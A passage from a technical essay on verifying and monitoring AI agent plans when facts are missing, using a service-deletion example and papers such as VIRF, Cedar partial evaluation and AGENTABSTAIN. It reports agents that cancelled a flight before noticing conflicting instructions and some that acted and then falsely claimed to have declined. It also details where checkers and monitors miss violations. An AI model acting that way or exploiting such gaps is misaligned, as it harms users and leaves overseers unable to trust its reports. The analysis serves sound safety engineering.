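| region not_in {US, unknown} | true | false | false |

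A rule that allows exports under the second condition lets customer data go to an archive whose location is unknown. The Terraform test that checked only for a region outside the EU had the same flaw. Nguyen and colleagues point out the problem and tell rule writers to add "unknown" to the excluded values, as in the last row.

Rules that refuse an action have the opposite weakness. One example rule in the paper refuses any action that would send confidential data to an external recipient. If the recipient's affiliation is unknown, the rule's condition is false, so the rule doesn't apply. If no other rule applies, VEPA abstains and leaves the decision to a fallback, which was a language model in one experiment. VEPA also abstains when nobody has written a rule for that kind of action, so the operator can't tell from an abstention whether a fact or a rule was missing.

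Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on three benchmarks of recorded agent behavior. By the last round, its rules covered 80% to 89% of new events. They compared decisions on the covered events using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that here gives equal weight to allowing and refusing correctly. VEPA scored 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety, 0.02 above the best alternative, and 0.76 on ATBench, 0.09 above the best alternative. No experiment measured how often an "unknown" field led to a wrong decision.

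A new rule can take effect after 13 supporting examples and no contradictions, when the median estimate of its error rate is just under 5%. Under the same statistical model, there is still a 5% chance that the true error rate exceeds 19%. If all 13 examples had complete fields, they also provide no evidence of how the rule behaves when a field is missing.

### The cost of an exact answer

Each open yes-or-no fact can double the number of possible states, so thirty silent services could leave more than a billion.

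The checker doesn't always have to visit every possible state. For R3 and a fixed sequence of actions, it only has to check the state in which every unrecorded call exists and the state in which none does. If the rule holds in the first, it holds in all of them, and if it fails in the second, it fails in all of them. This works because an additional caller can never make a deletion acceptable and any combination of unrecorded calls is possible.

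A checker that tests only the two extreme states can pass a faulty plan if the plan has branches. For example, the plan that halts only if both services call report-v1 respects R3 when both or neither call it, but violates R3 when exactly one does.

A solver can search for a bad state without listing every state, and it often finds one quickly, but no known method is fast in every case. Checking a fixed plan of deterministic actions from every possible state is co-NP-complete. A bad state is easy to confirm once found, but proving that none exists may take time that grows exponentially with the number of open facts. Finding a plan that works from every possible state is harder. With no information about the starting state, this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, and the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Classical planning, where the starting state is known, is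 PSPACE-complete and needs only polynomial memory.

*Validating Generalized Plans in the Presence of Incomplete Information* (Winslett, 1987) compares two methods for an agent that already has a plan and must now also avoid certain forbidden states, such as getting to the airport on time without speeding. The agent can turn the new constraints into extra preconditions on all its actions, or it can try to prove that the plan avoids the forbidden states in every possible world. Winslett concluded that the two methods are very similar in computational complexity, so adding preconditions probably won't save an engineer much computation.

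The company forbids any state in which a component calls something that no longer exists. Expressed as preconditions, this rule becomes "nobody calls x" on the delete tool and "x exists" on any tool that creates a connection. These preconditions are short and easy to read, but the checker still has to establish that nobody calls report-v1.

### Declaring one kind of record complete

A checker that assumed nothing about missing facts could never pass a plan that deletes report-v1. R3 covers every other component, and a list of eight services does not rule out a ninth, so the verdict would remain "unknown" however many services the agent queried. The count of four states avoided this problem only because it relied on the assumption that the company's inventory is complete. The checker has to assume that some records are complete, and the company has to decide which ones.

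In the 1990s, Oren Etzioni, Keith Golden and Daniel Weld developed a method for this while working on a software agent that used Unix commands. When such an agent lists a directory, it learns about every file in that directory but nothing about the rest of the disk. They recorded this with a local closed-world statement, written LCW(φ). It means that for every way of filling in the variables in φ, the agent knows whether the result is true or false. The company could use statements such as these:

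LCW( component(y) ): the inventory contains every component.

LCW( calls(mailer, x) ): mailer's list contains every service that mailer calls.

From the inventory statement and a statement like the second one for each other component, the checker can derive

LCW( component(y) ∧ calls(y, report-v1) )

which is the completeness that R3 needs. The checker may now treat an unrecorded caller of report-v1 as nonexistent. If one of the statements is missing, the checker returns "unknown" and can report which one. This is more precise than FORGE's sufficiency condition, which requires completeness for every relevant fact at once. The company can declare completeness for the services that already report their calls and withhold it for billing and mailer until the agent has asked them.

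A claim that a list is complete needs justification. If list_calls reads only mailer's configuration file, it can show that the list contains every call configured there, but not every call. The list would omit the call made by the monthly job, which is in a separate scheduler.

Actions can also destroy completeness, so the checker has to update the statements as it simulates the plan:

| Event | Effect on the statements |
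|---|---|
| The agent reads mailer's complete list | Mailer's calls become complete |
| The agent deletes a component | All statements remain |
| Somebody deploys a new release of mailer | The statement about mailer's calls lapses |
| Somebody adds a ninth service, listed in the inventory, whose calls are unknown | The inventory remains complete, but the combined statement that R3 needs lapses |

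The last row is the easiest to get wrong, because nothing the agent knew has become false. In the Unix equivalent, the agent knows the size of every file in a directory. If a file of unknown size appears and the agent sees its name, the agent still knows which files are in the directory but no longer knows all their sizes.

These updates affect the order of steps in the plan for report-v1. Suppose the traffic tool's contract allows it to rewrite connections when it switches users to report-v2. If the agent asks billing and mailer for completeness statements before the switch, the statements lapse at the switch, and the checker returns "unknown" for the deletion. In the revised plan, the agent asks after the switch, so the statements are still valid when it reaches the deletion.

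These statements are valid only if nobody else changes anything. Lobo and colleagues include actions that remove knowledge, such as tossing a coin, but they assume the agent acts in isolation and that what it knows is always correct. In a company where engineers deploy software all day, the checker can withdraw a statement only if it learns about the change that made the statement invalid.

### An open-world checker for a kitchen

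*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes VIRF, a system that applies the open-world assumption to plans written by a language model. Wu, Zheng and colleagues tested it on household tasks in a simulated kitchen. The language model proposes a plan, and a separate checker compares it with an ontology written in OWL. The ontology defines dangerous situations by the properties of the things in them. For example, unsafe use of a microwave means a microwave that is on and contains something made of metal.

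In one example, the plan is to heat a pot in a microwave in seven steps. The checker applies each step to a copy of the scene description and uses an OWL reasoner to infer what follows. The scene description doesn't record what the pot is made of, but the ontology states that all pots are metal. When the last step turns the microwave on, the reasoner classifies the situation as unsafe. The checker fills the gap with general knowledge, which is better than simply assuming that the pot is metal or that it isn't.

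The tested knowledge base contained 114 statements. A language model drafted 124 candidates from about 40 safety documents, and human experts accepted 92 of them, some after editing. The other 22 were 9 statements about actions and 13 common-sense rules written by hand.

VIRF has three verdicts. A safe plan runs, an unsafe one goes back to the planner with an explanation, and an unknown one leads to a question for the user, whose answer the system adds to its knowledge. However, the paper's detailed checking procedure returns only "safe" or "unsafe", and it returns "safe" whenever the plan's preconditions hold and the reasoner classifies nothing as unsafe. The program around OWL therefore applies negation as failure to danger, concluding that the kitchen is safe when it can't prove a hazard, even though OWL itself doesn't draw that conclusion.

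A checker can still flag a missing fact if someone has written a rule for it. One of VIRF's rules flags a running microwave that contains an object whose material is recorded as unknown. This resembles the last row of the table for VEPA, where the rule writer had to mention "unknown" explicitly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their system, which would not flag putting a cat in a microwave as unsafe without a suitable rule.

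### Is PDDL unsuitable?

Wu and colleagues chose an ontology partly because they consider PDDL "fundamentally unsuitable" for checking plans with incomplete information. They argue that if a sensor misses an object, a closed-world checker treats the object as nonexistent. And if nobody has recorded whether the stove works, the checker treats it as broken and rejects a reasonable plan. These are the false pass and false block from the comparison of R2 and R3, and a classical PDDL checker with incomplete records can make both errors.

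But planning researchers dropped the closed-world assumption long ago and kept this style of describing actions. *Representing Uncertainty in Simple Planners* (Goldman and Boddy) defines plans under incomplete information for actions written in STRIPS and ADL, two notations that PDDL later drew on. Goldman and Boddy also built Plinth, a planner that produces conditional plans. *Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) presents a planner whose plans succeed in every allowed state of the world. It builds a separate planning graph for each possible world, so the amount of computation again depends heavily on the number of states.

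Palacios and Geffner showed how a classical planner can solve problems in which some facts are unknown. Their translation replaces each fact p with two facts, "p is known to be true" and "p is known to be false". If neither is on the planner's list, p is unknown. The closed-world assumption does no harm here because the list of what is known is complete.

The objection applies to classical PDDL as it is ordinarily used, with one state and a list of true facts. It does not show that a checker that handles incomplete information needs an ontology. OWL's stronger advantage in VIRF is the inference about the pot.

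### What VIRF's results show

Wu and colleagues evaluated VIRF on 210 kitchen tasks from SafeAgentBench, after correcting the benchmark's errors and safety labels. The main comparison used Gemini 2.5 as the planner.

| | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Safe tasks wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Planner with the safety rules in its prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
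| VIRF, telling the planner only that the plan is invalid | 0.0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| VIRF with explanations | 0.0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

The clearest result is the benefit of explanations. Both versions of VIRF used the same checker and facts, but the version whose objections came with explanations completed 14 percentage points more tasks.

The zero in the first column is less impressive than it looks. By the researchers' count, simple one-step actions caused about 45% of the benchmark's hazards, mainly throwing, breaking, dirtying or dropping objects. VIRF's handwritten rules flag every such action. With only those rules, 1.0% of plans were hazardous, compared with 11.0% with only the rules drafted from documents. The planner with rules in its prompt also lacked the scene description that VIRF received, so comparing the two does not isolate the value of the checker. When the smaller Qwen-72B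 model wrote the plans, 1.3% of VIRF's plans were still hazardous, which shows that the checker misses some hazards and that the zero depended partly on the planner.

All these figures depend on a scene description that a person verified. The researchers captured three to five views of each scene, merged the descriptions their perception system produced, and had an expert correct the remaining errors. They did this to test the reasoning separately from the perception.

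Tested on its own across 30 scenes, the perception system reached 76.3% accuracy, compared with 35.8% for a more conventional detector. This "accuracy" is an F1 score on object labels, which combines missed and invented objects in one number, so it doesn't show how many objects the system missed. It also doesn't cover materials or states, such as "metal" or "hot", on which many of the safety rules depend. The experiments therefore don't establish how often VIRF would let a hazard through if it relied on its own perception system to identify what is in the kitchen.

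Wu and colleagues ran a small test with faulty descriptions. In one scene they recorded a plate as both plastic and metallic, in another they marked the contents of a spray bottle as unknown, and in a third they removed the knife from a task that required slicing a tomato. VIRF responded safely every time, by asking a question or rejecting the task.

### Objects that nobody perceived

The missing knife was easy to notice because the plan needed it. The checker searched for a knife, found none and stopped. A missing hazard is harder to notice, and the test did not include one. For example, one of VIRF's rules flags ammonia near bleach. If the perception system fails to detect the bleach, the scene description contains no object for the rule to apply to, so the reasoner classifies nothing as unsafe and the verdict is "safe".

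A checker can return "unknown" only for a specific question that it cannot answer. For example, it can be unknown whether a bottle contains bleach only if the description includes the bottle. If the bottle is missing, the open-world assumption keeps the reasoner from concluding that no bleach exists, but it doesn't trigger a check for bleach. Wu and colleagues write that a missed object would leave the verifier unable to detect the hazard, and they chose the slower perception system because it finds more objects.

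A ninth service missing from the inventory has the same effect on R3. The checker can mark mailer's calls as unknown because the inventory lists mailer. The inventory has no entry for the ninth service, so none of the four possible states includes a call from that service to report-v1.

The company can reduce this risk by having the agent read report-v1's log of incoming requests instead of checking what each known service calls. The log may include callers that are not in the inventory. It has to cover more than a month, or it could miss the job that runs on the first of the month.

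## Choosing what to do when the verdict is "unknown"

The original plan for report-v1 gets an "unknown" under R3. The company should decide what happens next before the first such case arrives, and it has six main options:

| Response | For report-v1 | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the fact | Call list_calls for billing and mailer | Often takes seconds | The answer may be wrong or go out of date |
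| Ask a person | Ask mailer's owner | People know things that no tool records | Slow, and attention is limited |
| Add a branch | Halt if either service calls report-v1, otherwise delete it | The checker can approve the plan before anyone knows the answer | Works only if the agent can learn the fact before the risky step |
| Record an assumption | Delete, assuming that mailer makes no such call | Work continues | A wrong assumption breaks the rule |
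| Commit to the supported part | Export and test the data, then check again | Makes progress without touching R3 | May leave a half-finished job |
| Refuse | Leave report-v1 running | Cannot cause a false pass | The task stays undone |

Several of these options can be combined. Soteria could verify the revised plan in advance because the plan obtains the fact and branches on the answer.

The right response depends partly on what is missing. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap. If a call lacks a required argument, the agent should ask the user for it. If the agent cannot confirm something about the environment, it should run one limited check and hand the task to a person if that is inconclusive. If nobody has authorized a high-impact action, the agent should explain the consequences and request approval. In all three cases, the system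 blocks the next tool call but keeps the task open. Mailer's unknown connections are a gap of the second kind, so an engineer who approves the deletion without knowing them has not filled it.

The checker can run the query itself, which keeps the agent from altering the answer. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluation by language models is moving in this direction. Conventional judge models work only from the material they receive, while newer systems open files, rerun code or query a database before giving a verdict. The gains so far are uneven, though the benchmarks compared mostly measured preferences rather than the ability to find evidence.

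An agent that commits only to the supported part of a plan needs a good place to stop. Exporting and testing report-v1's data affects no caller, so the agent can do both while somebody finds out about mailer. It should probably stop before it switches traffic, even if the rules allow that step, because stopping after the switch would leave the company running two half-used services.

### Returning the condition that is still open

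A policy engine normally returns "allow" or "deny" for a complete request. Partial evaluation lets it process a request with missing information. According to Open Policy Agent's *Partial Evaluation*, the caller marks some inputs as unknown, and the engine evaluates everything that does not depend on them. It then returns a new, smaller policy, usually called the residual.

For the deletion of report-v1, the four services that report their calls have settled their part of R3, so those conditions drop out. The residual is:

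¬calls(billing, report-v1) ∧ ¬calls(mailer, report-v1)

This is more useful than the word "unknown" because it lists the two queries the agent has to make and can serve as the guard on the branch that deletes the service. If one of the four had reported a call, the plan would fail whatever billing and mailer reported. *Partial Evaluation Cedar Meeting*, a set of notes from a working meeting, calls this a "hopelessness" check. It avoids fetching facts when the engine is certain to deny the request anyway.

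Cedar is an open-source language for policies about who may do what to which resource. Its partial evaluator needs the action and the types of the user and the resource, but not their identities. It returns a decision, which may be empty, and the residual policies. Later, the program can call "reauthorize" with the complete request and the full data. According to Cedar's formal specification, this function works like ordinary authorization but uses the residuals in place of the original policies.

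Two details in Cedar's documentation matter for R3. First, an object's attributes must be either all known or all unknown. If the company stores report-v1's callers as an attribute of report-v1, two missing answers make that whole attribute unknown, and the four reports are lost. Storing each service's outgoing calls with that service avoids this. Second, a program can load data on demand, fetching objects as the evaluator needs them. If the program returns "None" for an object, Cedar treats the object as nonexistent. Returning "None" after a timeout as well would therefore accidentally reintroduce the closed-world assumption.

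Cedar's partial evaluation is still experimental, and the meeting notes report that customers who try it find it too raw and give up. *Beyond Denial* (2026) demonstrates how an agent might use it, in a single scenario with no measurements. The agent has to create a file, and the policy allows writing only in two temporary folders. Without partial evaluation, the agent tries a system folder, is denied, and then chooses a permitted one. With partial evaluation, the system queries Cedar for the locations the policy allows and puts the residual into the agent's prompt, and the agent's first attempt succeeds.

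In both versions, Cedar still evaluates the full policy on the concrete request just before the write. The company should do the same for R3, because the residual has the four services' reports built into it. If one of those services starts calling report-v1 in the meantime, a test of the residual alone will miss it.

### What the options cost

Suppose that billing and mailer each call report-v1 with a probability of 5%, independently of each other. The probability that deletion breaks R3 is then

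1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975

or 9.75%. Suppose also that a violation costs the company 100, a refusal 5 and a query 1. The expected costs are:

- Delete without asking: 0.0975 × 100 = 9.75
- Refuse: 5
- Ask both services and refuse if either calls report-v1: 2 + 0.0975 × 5 ≈ 2.49

Asking one service at a time and stopping at the first caller brings the cost down slightly, to 2.44.

An agent that judges each query on its own would never start asking, because deletion can have a lower expected loss than refusal only after both queries are answered. If billing turns out not to call report-v1, the 5% risk from mailer still gives deletion an expected loss of 5, the same as refusing, and the query has added a loss of 1.

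The two services may not be independent. If both use the same reporting library, perhaps either both call report-v1 or neither does. If the company once moved a reporting job from one to the other, perhaps at most one of them calls it. The probability that each service calls it is still 5% in every column below.

| | Independent | Both or neither | Never both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 9.75 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
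| Refuse | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Ask billing only, delete if it makes no call | 6.00 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Ask both | 2.49 | 2.25 | 2.50 |

When the services always agree, one query is enough, and deleting without asking has no higher expected loss than refusing. When they sometimes disagree, asking billing alone has a lower expected loss than asking both only if mailer calls report-v1 in at least 79% of the cases in which billing does.

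Queries can also return wrong answers. If list_calls misses 10% of the real connections, asking both has an expected loss of 3.39, which rises to 4.30 at 20%. Once the tool misses more than about 28%, refusing has the lower expected loss. False alarms do less damage. If the tool finds every real connection but also reports a connection in 10% of the cases where none exists, the expected loss is 3.34, because the agent sometimes refuses unnecessarily. Calling list_calls again helps only if its errors vary from call to call. If it misses the monthly job every time, report-v1's log of incoming requests is a better second source.

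Nobody at the company knows that the probability of a violation is 5%, but they don't need an exact figure. With these costs, and if both services answer accurately, asking both is the cheapest of the three main options whenever the probability is between about 2% and 60%.

Below 2%, deleting without asking has the lowest expected cost. At 0.5% for each service, its expected cost is about 1.00, compared with 2.05 for asking. A checker that requires R3 to hold in every possible state would still stop the deletion. As in *Evidence-Guided Recovery*, the strict check can determine which options are permissible, and those options can then be ranked by expected cost. Deleting without asking is then permissible only if somebody records the assumption behind it and takes responsibility for it.

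### How far to plan ahead

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares conservative agents, which plan only as far as their observations support, with aggressive agents, which guess the missing facts and plan all the way to the goal. In the main test, an agent has to fetch a coin in a building with nine rooms. It knows which room contains the coin but not how the rooms connect. Some aggressive agents also receive statistics, for example that room 3 is directly west of room 8 in 83% of the buildings.

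The table gives averages per problem when the language model wrote the plan itself. Each range covers three models: DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. A failed attempt normally means that the simulator rejected a move.

| | Failed attempts | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.00–0.09 | 4.23–4.45 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 2.61–3.10 | 3.61–4.09 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.47–1.62 | 2.47–2.62 |

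Nearly every agent in the table reached the coin, so the designs differed mainly in how many calls they made and how often they failed along the way. Guessing without statistics saved few calls and caused many failures. Guessing with statistics saved about 40% of the calls but still caused about 1.5 failures per problem.

In another version, the model described the building in PDDL and a conventional planner found the route. Here the aggressive models treated the statistics almost as facts, especially those with high percentages. Once a model writes a guessed connection into the file, nothing distinguishes it from an observed one. When Gemini received the statistics, its mistakes about connections it had already been told about or seen also rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem, and in some cases it reasserted a connection it had found to be absent. All the statistics were accurate, because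 Huang and colleagues calculated them from the test problems, so the experiment does not show how inaccurate ones would affect the models.

The conservative design sometimes failed more often than the aggressive one. In a simulated household where the agents had to move objects between rooms, its PDDL version did so with both models that ran the full test. Qwen solved at most 30% of those problems with either PDDL version.

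These simulators reject an action based on a wrong guess and leave the agent where it was, so they catch errors that the checker would otherwise have to catch. The company's delete tool, by contrast, would delete report-v1 even though mailer still needs it. Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning where failures are serious or irreversible, though they have not tested this outside the simulators. They also tried a hybrid that starts aggressively and becomes conservative after a number of failures. This was a reasonable compromise for several models, but it would not suit deletions because the first mistake could already remove something that is needed.

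### Which assumptions a plan may rest on

Planning on guessed facts is a form of assumption-based planning. In a more careful form, somebody states the assumption A separately, and the checker tests the plan only in the possible states where A holds:

for every s in B(o) in which A holds: run(π, s) ⊨ φ

The verdict becomes "pass if A", which is of little use if A is badly chosen. If A is "no service calls report-v1", it repeats R3, and any plan that deletes only report-v1 satisfies the rule. If A contradicts the records, no possible state remains to be tested, so every plan passes, including one that deletes billing.

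The agent may also be able to make an assumption false. Suppose the checker has proved that no customer loses a report, assuming that mailer keeps running. A plan that shuts mailer down makes that assumption false, so the proof no longer applies. In 2019, Aminof, De Giacomo, Murano and Rubin excluded such cases from planning with temporal logic by requiring that a statement count as an assumption about the environment only if the environment can keep it true whatever the agent does. "Mailer keeps running" fails this test if the agent can stop mailer, while "Nobody deploys a new release of mailer between steps 5 and 6" passes if only the engineers can deploy.

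That test excludes assumptions that the agent could undermine, but it does not show that the rest are true. The company also needs a reason to believe them, such as a deployment freeze for that hour. The record of each assumption should state who accepted it, the evidence for it, which steps depend on it and when it expires. A monitor can then watch for signs that the assumption has failed. A warning after step 6 comes too late for report-v1, so the safest assumptions for a deletion are those that somebody can enforce until the deletion is complete.

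### Leaving the decision to the agent

A simpler rule is to have the agent stop whenever it is unsure. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change to the request, the environment or the tools, and the agent should carry out one and decline or ask for clarification on the other. In one example, the agent has to confirm from two sources that a document is the 2024 version, but the file's metadata gives 2024 and the official registry gives 2025. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right, because it fails one of the two tasks each time.

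Of 17 models available in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The average was 45.7%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but stopped correctly in only 59.1% of the tasks they should not have. They did worst on pairs with conflicting evidence (28% correct) and best on pairs with a missing tool (67%). The models were no more careful when an action would change the environment than when the task only asked for information.

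Sometimes the reason to stop appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of such failures, the agent had already received the decisive result from a tool and continued anyway. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before they detected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of all runs where the agent should have stopped, it carried out the action and then falsely reported that it had declined.

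Language models generated the tasks and environments, but three human reviewers rated 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little. The scoring was strict, since an agent that stopped without giving a reason failed the task even though it did no harm. Newer Claude and Gemini models stopped correctly more often than their predecessors, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at stopping. An operator therefore cannot count on the next model to stop when it should. If the checker returns "unknown" for the deletion of report-v1, the system should block the call rather than pass the verdict to the agent as advice.

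### Three verdicts in practice

In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a checker for financial agents that accepts an answer, rejects it or abstains. A language model extracts the figures behind an answer, with their periods, units and sources, and fixed rules then check them. The checker accepts an answer only if every applicable check passes, rejects it if a check proves a violation, and abstains if the evidence is insufficient. It also abstains when a check that can only estimate reports a failure, because an estimate does not prove a violation.

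| Test set | Accepted (of these, wrong) | Rejected (of these, correct) | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 357 analyses in several steps | 90 (21) | 200 (65) | 67 |
| 600 subtotals, checked against official filings | 485 (1) | 111 (17) | 4 |
| 600 answers based on a passage and a table (FinQA) | 446 (49) | 71 (46) | 83 |

The checker performed best where it could consult the figures that companies had filed with the US financial regulator. There, it abstained on 4 of 600 answers and accepted one wrong answer. On the analyses, it abstained on 33 correct answers and 34 wrong ones, so always accepting or always rejecting those answers would have been wrong about half the time.

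The rejections are less reassuring, because 46 of the 71 rejected answers in the FinQA set were correct, although the checker is supposed to reject an answer only after proving a violation. The proof relies on what the language model extracted, so a wrong period or unit can produce a false violation. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. A judge model rejected far more correct FinQA answers (333). On the analyses, it rejected only 12 correct ones, compared with FinVerify's 65, but accepted 120 wrong ones, compared with FinVerify's 21. The judge did not have the filings or the tables behind the analyses, so those comparisons partly reflect the difference in evidence rather than in method.

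An official list can expose a missing item. One rejected answer gave Texas Instruments' current assets as $8,946 million, the sum of four correct figures. Checking each figure individually would have found no error, but the company's filing defines the total as the sum of five items, and the answer left out inventory, worth $4,804 million. R3 needs a similar list of everything that might call report-v1, and the only one available is the inventory of services.

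### Too many questions

An operator may object that an agent that constantly asks questions is useless, and that people who receive many requests start approving them without reading them. A preliminary test by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, covering 144 scenarios and seven model families, gives some support to the first objection. Their checks blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions, but only 75% to 92% of the authorized scenarios remained usable.

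The second complaint can be tested with the invented numbers. Suppose that asking an engineer costs 1 and that an engineer who reads the question always answers correctly. The expected cost is then 1.49, less than that of querying both services. If the engineer approves half of all such questions unread, the expected cost rises to 6.12. Refusing is the better choice once the engineer approves more than about 38% of them unread. The engineer also gets little warning of the problem, because about 90 of every 100 such deletions are harmless.

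The objection is a good reason to ask people less often, and the agent can learn much of what it needs to know without asking anyone. Tools can answer factual questions such as what mailer calls. The hopelessness check removes questions whose answers cannot change the verdict. The company can also store an answer as a local closed-world statement that remains valid until mailer's next release, so one answer can serve several plans.

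The wording of the question matters too, because an owner may say yes to "May I retire report-v1?" without checking, but has to look to answer "Which of mailer's jobs use report-v1, including the monthly ones?" Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian draw on research into designed friction, which places small interruptions at moments of real uncertainty instead of slowing everything down. The system also needs a rule for unanswered questions. For a deletion, it should treat silence as a refusal. Report-v1 then keeps running until somebody replies, which costs the company 5 in this example.

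## Monitoring the plan while it runs

A verified plan protects report-v1 only if the agent follows it and nothing relevant changes. A monitor checks each proposed call, together with the trace so far, before the host program runs it. In He and colleagues' tests, Soteria's monitor removed all the violations that remained after verification. A monitor has more evidence than a checker run on the plan in advance, because it has the tools' actual results, but the agent's later actions are still unknown.

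### From a rule to a monitor

A monitor has to judge a trace that is still unfinished, so it considers every way the trace could continue. Under the standard definition, given for example by Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, there are three verdicts:

- satisfied, if every continuation satisfies the rule
- violated, if every continuation breaks it
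- undecided, otherwise

The first two are final, since no later event can change them.

A trace can continue in infinitely many ways, so the monitor uses automata instead of trying each continuation. A program translates the rule into one automaton and its negation into another. In each, it marks the states from which some continuation is accepted. It then makes both automata deterministic, so that every trace leads to exactly one state, and runs them side by side. When a trace leaves the marked states of the rule's automaton, no continuation can satisfy the rule, and the verdict is "violated". When it leaves the marked states of the other automaton, no continuation can break the rule, and the verdict is "satisfied".

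For report-v1, R2 was G( delete_v1 → O verified_v1 ), and its monitor has three states:

| State | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No successful test yet | undecided | The agent may still test first or delete first |
| Successful test done | satisfied | The test stays in the past whatever follows |
| Deleted without a test | violated | No later action can put a test before the deletion |

The monitor adds each proposed call to the trace and blocks the call if the verdict on a rule becomes "violated". It doesn't block a call because a verdict is undecided, since many rules never reach "satisfied" during the run. If a rule forbids the agent to do something, the agent could always break it with its next action, so a monitor that stopped the agent at every undecided verdict would stop it before step 1.

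### When an event is missing

So far the monitor has seen every event. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on monitoring with partial information, defines the verdict over all executions that are consistent with the observations. Let T(o) be the set of traces consistent with observation o, and let t·u be trace t followed by a continuation u that the system could produce:

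satisfied: for every t in T(o) and every u, t·u ⊨ φ
violated: for every t in T(o) and every u, t·u ⊭ φ

Any other case is undecided. A verdict can now be undecided because of what may still happen or because the monitor has not observed some facts about the run so far. The monitor can distinguish these causes by computing the ordinary verdict for each trace in T(o). If all of them are undecided, it can let the agent continue. If some are violated and others are not, the monitor has not observed a relevant fact about what has already happened, and waiting may not reveal it.

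Suppose that the agent follows the revised plan for report-v1 and the host program numbers its log entries, but entry 2, the test of the copy, is lost. The monitor for R2 then has to keep a set of states:

| Log entry | States the monitor may be in |
|---|---|
| 1. Export | no test |
| 2. (lost) | no test, tested, deleted without a test |
| 3. Switch traffic | no test, tested, deleted without a test |
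| 4 and 5. Ask billing and mailer | no test, tested, deleted without a test |
| 6. Proposed deletion, if it runs | tested, deleted without a test |

At entry 6, R2 is permanently satisfied in one state and permanently violated in the other, so the verdict is undecided only because of the lost entry. The monitor should stop the deletion and have the agent run the test again. If the test succeeds and report-v1 is still on the service list, the monitor can rule out every state except "tested".

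Ferrando and Malvone point out that standard monitors treat a missing proposition as false. Such a monitor would stay in "no test" and block the deletion even though the agent had tested the copy. If the lost entry were instead a deletion without a test, the monitor would miss the violation and report "satisfied" after the next successful test.

In one example, a rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste and may abandon its mission only if it detects gamma radiation. If the rover returns to base and the trace contains no radiation, the standard monitor reports a violation, even though the sensor may have failed. One remedy is to replace each proposition with two, one for "true" and one for "false", much as Palacios and Geffner did for planning.

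The monitor can detect the gap because of the numbering. Without the numbering, it would have to allow for unlogged events anywhere in the trace and could rarely reach a final verdict.

Sometimes a missing value does not affect the result. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) describes a rule that the last three readings of a processor's load must not total more than 15. The first reading is lost but must lie between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. The monitor keeps a running total, adding each new reading and subtracting the one that drops out. When the fourth reading arrives, the lost one drops out and the total is 16, which breaks the rule whatever the lost value was.

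A monitor that stores only ranges has a total between 10 and 14 after three readings. Adding 7 and subtracting a number between 1 and 5 gives a range of 12 to 20, so the verdict is undecided. A symbolic monitor calls the lost reading x and calculates

x + 4 + 5 + 7 − x = 16

which is a definite violation. The ranges fail for the same reason as Kleene's truth tables, because they treat two appearances of one unknown as if they were independent. The symbolic method can need more and more memory as unknown values accumulate. Kallwies and colleagues show that a fixed amount is enough for yes-or-no facts alone or for linear arithmetic alone, but not for the two combined.

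### Rules that no monitor can settle

In Bollig's definition, a rule is monitorable if, from every point in a run, some finite continuation would lead to a final verdict. The rule GF report, which requires an agent that runs indefinitely to report its status infinitely often, is not monitorable. After any finite trace, the agent might keep reporting forever or never report again, so a monitor can never reach a final verdict.

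A deadline solves most of this problem. If the rule requires a report at least once an hour, the monitor can flag a violation after an hour without one. The problem also disappears if the run ends, because GF report then only requires a report at the last step. However, the monitor has to wait until that step to decide.

Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, argue that rules of this kind can still be worth monitoring. One of their formulas can be satisfied in two ways. If the trace begins with one event, a later event can settle the rule, but if it begins with another, no later event can. Their partial monitor detects when a final verdict is no longer possible and stops, which frees memory and computing power. An operator should make sure that the monitor reports when it has stopped, because otherwise it looks the same as one that has found no violation.

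Poor visibility can make even a simple rule impossible to monitor. In one of Bollig's examples, an error produces no observable event, so faulty and fault-free runs look identical. R3 has the same problem if nothing records mailer's connections. In another example, a sign always follows the error, but it can take any length of time to appear. Mailer's monthly job would give a sign within a month by failing because report-v1 is gone. That would be too late to prevent the damage, but it could help the company repair it.

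### Earlier verdicts from declared assumptions

An assumption rules out some traces and continuations, so the monitor can sometimes reach a verdict sooner. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) gives an abstract example that fits a deployment freeze. The rule requires an operator to confirm the freeze within the first 10 minutes and forbids software deployments in the first 20. Without assumptions, the monitor cannot report "satisfied" before minute 20.

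Now assume that each confirmation prevents deployments for the next ten minutes. If the operator confirms at minute 0 and minute 10, the monitor can report "satisfied" at minute 10, even without access to the deployment log. The method also works when the confirmation times are inexact. If the operator confirms at minute 0, between minutes 6 and 7, and between minutes 15 and 16, the monitor can report "satisfied" at minute 16.

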